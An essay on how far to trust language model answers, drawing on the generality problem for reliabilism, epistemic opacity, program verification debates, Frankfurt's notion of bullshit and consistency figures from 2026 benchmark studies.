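Evidence of reliability is always about a class of cases, and every answer belongs to many classes. Goldman himself saw the difficulty of choosing which class to use, and Conee and Feldman (1998) developed it into the best-known objection to his theory, reliabilism, in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*.

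In their example, Smith looks out of the window, sees a maple tree and believes that there is a maple nearby. She formed her belief by sight, which is fairly reliable. She also formed it by recognising the shape of maple leaves, which is more reliable, and by identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction (the window), which is usually very unreliable. A reliabilist has to say which of these processes determines whether her belief is justified.

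The same thing happens with a language model. Suppose a model answers 10,000 test questions and gets 9,700 right, or 97%. The test includes 200 questions about how medicines interact, and the model gets only 120 of those right, or 60%. The overall score hides this weakness because removing those questions would raise the score only to 97.8%.

A user who asks about two medicines should therefore expect a success rate closer to 60% than 97%. But suppose 50 of the 200 questions came with the medicines' official leaflets, and the model got 47 of those right (94%). Without a leaflet, it got 73 out of 150 right (about 49%). So the chance that the user's answer is right seems to be 97%, 60%, 94% or 49%, depending on how we describe the question and whether the user attached a leaflet. If we keep adding details, we end up with a class that contains only this question. The success rate is then either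 0% or 100%, and we can't tell which without knowing the correct answer.

Conee and Feldman say that a solution needs a general rule for choosing the class, not a separate choice for each case. The rule must give sensible verdicts, and it must not be some other theory of justification under a different name. They looked for such a rule in everyday categories, in psychology and in the context of a conversation, and found none. Everyday categories, for example, are too broad, because a quick glance is enough to know that there is a tree in the garden but not how many leaves it has. They conclude that process reliabilism looks hopeless.

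Michael Bishop replies that every plausible theory of justification has this problem, but Conee (2013), in *The specificity of the generality problem*, argues that only reliabilism and a few similar theories have it. According to an overview on the online philosophy archive PhilArchive, it is still undecided whether anyone has a satisfactory solution.

A user only needs a good estimate of the chance that the answer is right, which is easier than finding the one class that settles whether a belief is justified. If they know something about their question that affects how often the model succeeds, such as its subject or whether they attached a leaflet, they should narrow the class accordingly. But a narrower class contains fewer results, so its score is less precise. A score of 60% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points on 200 questions and about 22 points on five. So a user generally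 wants the narrowest relevant class that still contains plenty of results, and the overall score of 97% will rarely come from that class.

### Trusting a process that nobody can follow

Instead of relying on these statistics, a user might try to check how the model reached its answer. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to someone who doesn't know all the parts of it that matter for justifying the result. It is essentially opaque if, given human limits, that person couldn't know them all. Durán and Formanek (2018) add in *Grounds for trust* that following a process requires both access to its steps and the ability to check them.

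With an open model such as Llama 3 8B, anyone can record every multiplication the model does. But there are roughly 8 billion for each token, so checking one per second without a break would take about 250 years per token, and would confirm only the arithmetic. Nobody chose what the steps in a language model would stand for, unlike in a weather simulation, where scientists chose the equations, so a step might calculate the air pressure over one part of France.

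Users can read a model's chain of thought. If it contains a valid argument from true premises, that argument supports its conclusion whether or not it describes what happened inside the network. This helps users who can follow the argument, but most people who ask about drug interactions, for example, aren't pharmacologists and may not be able to.

Durán and Formanek argue that scientists can still be justified in believing the results of an opaque simulation if they have good evidence from outside it that it is reliable. They call this view computational reliabilism, and they say it could extend to other uses of computers, given suitable methods. They list four kinds of evidence:

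1. Verification and validation, which are tests of whether the program correctly solves the equations it is meant to solve, and whether its results match the real world
2. Robustness analysis, which looks for results that several different models share
3. A history of successes and failures with the same techniques
4. The judgement of experts

Language models are hard to verify, because there are no equations that a correct answer about medicines must satisfy. Validation is easier, since testers can compare a model's answers with known ones.

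Durán and Formanek illustrate robustness with two simulations of an epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people and their contacts, and the other divided the population into regions linked by travel. Their predictions of when the epidemic would peak were close, but the regional simulation had 5% to 10% more of the population catching the disease. This gave scientists a reason to trust the predicted timing more than the predicted size. A user can similarly ask several language models the same question, or ask it in different ways, and be more suspicious of the details that change. Agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because models trained on much the same text can make the same mistake.

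A method's past success is a reason to trust it only on similar tasks. Durán and Formanek warn against relying on a method in one field because it worked in a completely different one. They think expert judgement is rather weak evidence by itself, although it matters more in fields such as climate science, where data for testing are scarce.

Durán and Formanek also require the evidence to be reliable, which isn't always true of tests for language models. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known test of expert knowledge, and found 16 whose official answers were wrong or physically impossible. On those questions, a model's correct answer could be marked wrong. Each check on a model may therefore need its own check, and Durán and Formanek admit they can't say where this should end.

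### What a proof about a program can show

An engineer can prove that a calculator's program is correct, which may seem to justify a better kind of trust, but computer scientists were already arguing about such proofs in the 1970s. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that mathematicians come to trust a proof by reading it, explaining it to colleagues and using it in their own work, which is also how they find mistakes. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before another mathematician found the flaw. De Millo and colleagues thought nobody would check proofs about programs in this way, because they are long, shallow and boring.

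"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" describes a programmer who feeds a 300-line program into an automatic verifier and gets back 20,000 lines of proof and the word "VERIFIED". The programmer now knows that the program matches its formal specification, but not within what limits it will work or what will happen outside them. The proof also doesn't show that the specification captures what the program is supposed to do, and the two can differ widely. A specification for the French national railway's payroll, for example, had to cover more than 3,000 pay rates.

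A *Letter to the Editor* in the same journal accused them of comparing sensible engineering with a kind of verification that only its most naive supporters believed in. Some of their predictions were also wrong. They said that for a real program the message would never read "VERIFIED", but Recto (2020), in *On Proofs, Programs, and Houses*, points to two working programs with computer-checked proofs, the C compiler CompCert and the operating system core seL4. Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is even harder to reconcile with their account, because people accepted it before anyone could have read its 17 million lines.

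In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer raised an objection that better proof checkers can't remove. Put simply:

1. A proof about a program shows what an abstract machine would do.
2. Only observation can tell us whether a physical machine behaves like the abstract one.
3. Therefore no proof can guarantee what a physical machine will do.

In 1994, a mathematician found that Intel's Pentium chip got some divisions wrong. It gave 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 as about 1.33374, when the answer is about 1.33382. A program with a flawless proof of correctness would have printed the same wrong number on that chip.

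Fetzer is right about this, so even our trust in a calculator depends partly on its track record. But a calculator is still less doubtful than a language model. De Millo and colleagues say that when engineers call a bridge reliable, they never mean that it is perfect. In that sense calculators are extremely reliable, and most language models aren't yet.

### Calculators, experts and models

Besides having a low error rate, calculators are consistent across problems. The same circuit handles every multiplication, so a calculator that gets a thousand varied products right will almost certainly get the next one right too, as long as the answer fits on the display. Its success rate is nearly 100% whether we class 17 × 24 as a multiplication, a problem with two-digit numbers or a problem done on a particular day. The generality problem matters in practice only when success rates vary a lot between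 classes, as they do for people and language models.

| | Calculator | Human expert | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can the user inspect? | The answer, by doing the sum another way | The expert's reasons, sources and replies to questions | The model's stated reasons and sources, which may not reflect how it got the answer |
| What is the track record? | Decades of use, with nearly the same success on every sum | Qualifications and past work in a known field | Test scores that vary by subject and apply to a particular version |
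| Who answers for mistakes? | Mainly the manufacturer | The expert, who may lose a licence or a lawsuit | Often the person who relied on the model |

A human expert's success rate varies too, but we can usually tell roughly where it drops. Few people would ask a heart surgeon to check a lease, and if they did, the surgeon would probably send them to a lawyer. A language model answers medical and legal questions in the same fluent style, so the style doesn't help us tell where its success rate drops.

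The last row of the table matters for reliability as well as fairness, because an expert who could lose a licence has a strong reason to check an answer or decline to give one. In 2023 two New York lawyers submitted a legal brief with cases that ChatGPT had made up. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm, not OpenAI. The lawyers could have looked up the cases and found that they didn't exist, but most people can't check medical advice that easily.

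### Does it matter that a model doesn't care about truth?

We also tend to trust experts because we think they care whether they are right. Some philosophers argue that language models can't be trusted in this way, and that what they produce is bullshit. They use the word in the sense of the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A liar pays attention to the truth in order to hide it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care what the truth is. The argument goes:

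1. Statements made without any concern for their truth are bullshit.
2. A language model has no concern for truth, because its designers built it to produce convincing text.
3. Therefore a language model's statements are bullshit, even when they are true.

People who make this argument also dislike the word "hallucination", because it suggests that the model normally perceives the world and occasionally misperceives it.

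*Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* objects that Frankfurt's concept of bullshit doesn't apply to something that isn't an agent. This is a good objection to the claim that a model tries to mislead people about what it is doing, because that would require intentions. It is less effective against the weaker claim that a model lacks concern for truth, since anything without attitudes lacks that concern.

But the weaker claim has little bearing on whether to believe an answer. We trust a thermometer's reading even though the thermometer doesn't care about the temperature. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Armstrong used this comparison in 1973 to explain knowledge. He said a belief can reliably indicate the truth, as a good thermometer reliably indicates the temperature.

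A defender of the argument could answer that a thermometer's design makes its reading depend on the temperature, while a language model's design makes its text depend on what sounds convincing. This is a better argument, but it rests on a claim about what the text depends on, which we can test. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is right whenever the room is at 20 degrees, and we can expose the fault by changing the room's temperature. We can test a language model in the same way, by changing the details of a question and checking whether the answer changes correctly. A model might pass this test for arithmetic and fail it for people's birthdays.

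The argument is right about a real danger in how people read. When a person gives a case name, a court and a page number, these details are some evidence that the person looked the case up, because inventing them would be risky and take effort. A language model can produce the same details as easily as any other text. Users should therefore give precise details and a confident tone much less weight than they would if a person had written the answer.

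### Right once or right every time

Someone who relies on test results still has to choose the right figure. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question, about a picture of coffee mugs, is how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, so that the researchers could measure how consistently a model is right as well as how often.

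| What the user wants | The figure they need | Result for the five best models |
|---|---|---|
| A single answer, used once | How often one try is right | 96% to 98% |
| An automatic process that nobody reviews | How often the model is right every time, across repeated tries and variants | 85.8% on average |
| Candidate answers for a good checker to test | How often at least one of four tries is right | 100% |

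These figures are easy to confuse. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that even the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, "fails nearly 8% of the time". The 8% comes from the model's consistency score of 92.4%, so it doesn't mean that 8% of its individual answers are wrong.

Chance would explain much of the drop from about 97% to 86%. If each of four answers has a 97% chance of being right and the errors are independent, all four are right about 89% of the time. More interestingly, the models sometimes failed at tasks they could usually do, which makes their mistakes harder to predict. If the errors had all been in the same few families, consistency would have stayed near 97%, and users could have learned which tasks to avoid.

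A single run can also hide a big difference between models. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it* (2026) compared GPT-6 Astra with the cheaper GPT-6 Sol on 25 engineering problems. The margins of error on their first scores overlapped. But in repeated tests, Astra solved all 25 problems in all three runs, while Sol solved only 16 of them every time. This difference in consistency matters far more than the first scores for a process that runs every night without supervision.

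These figures don't measure success on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong at least once in four tries. That excluded the many easy questions those models always got right. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so a shop that uses a model to count stock in photographs should probably expect more mistakes than one that uses it to sort typed invoices. Either shop would learn more by running the model several times on two hundred of its own photographs or invoices and checking the results by hand.
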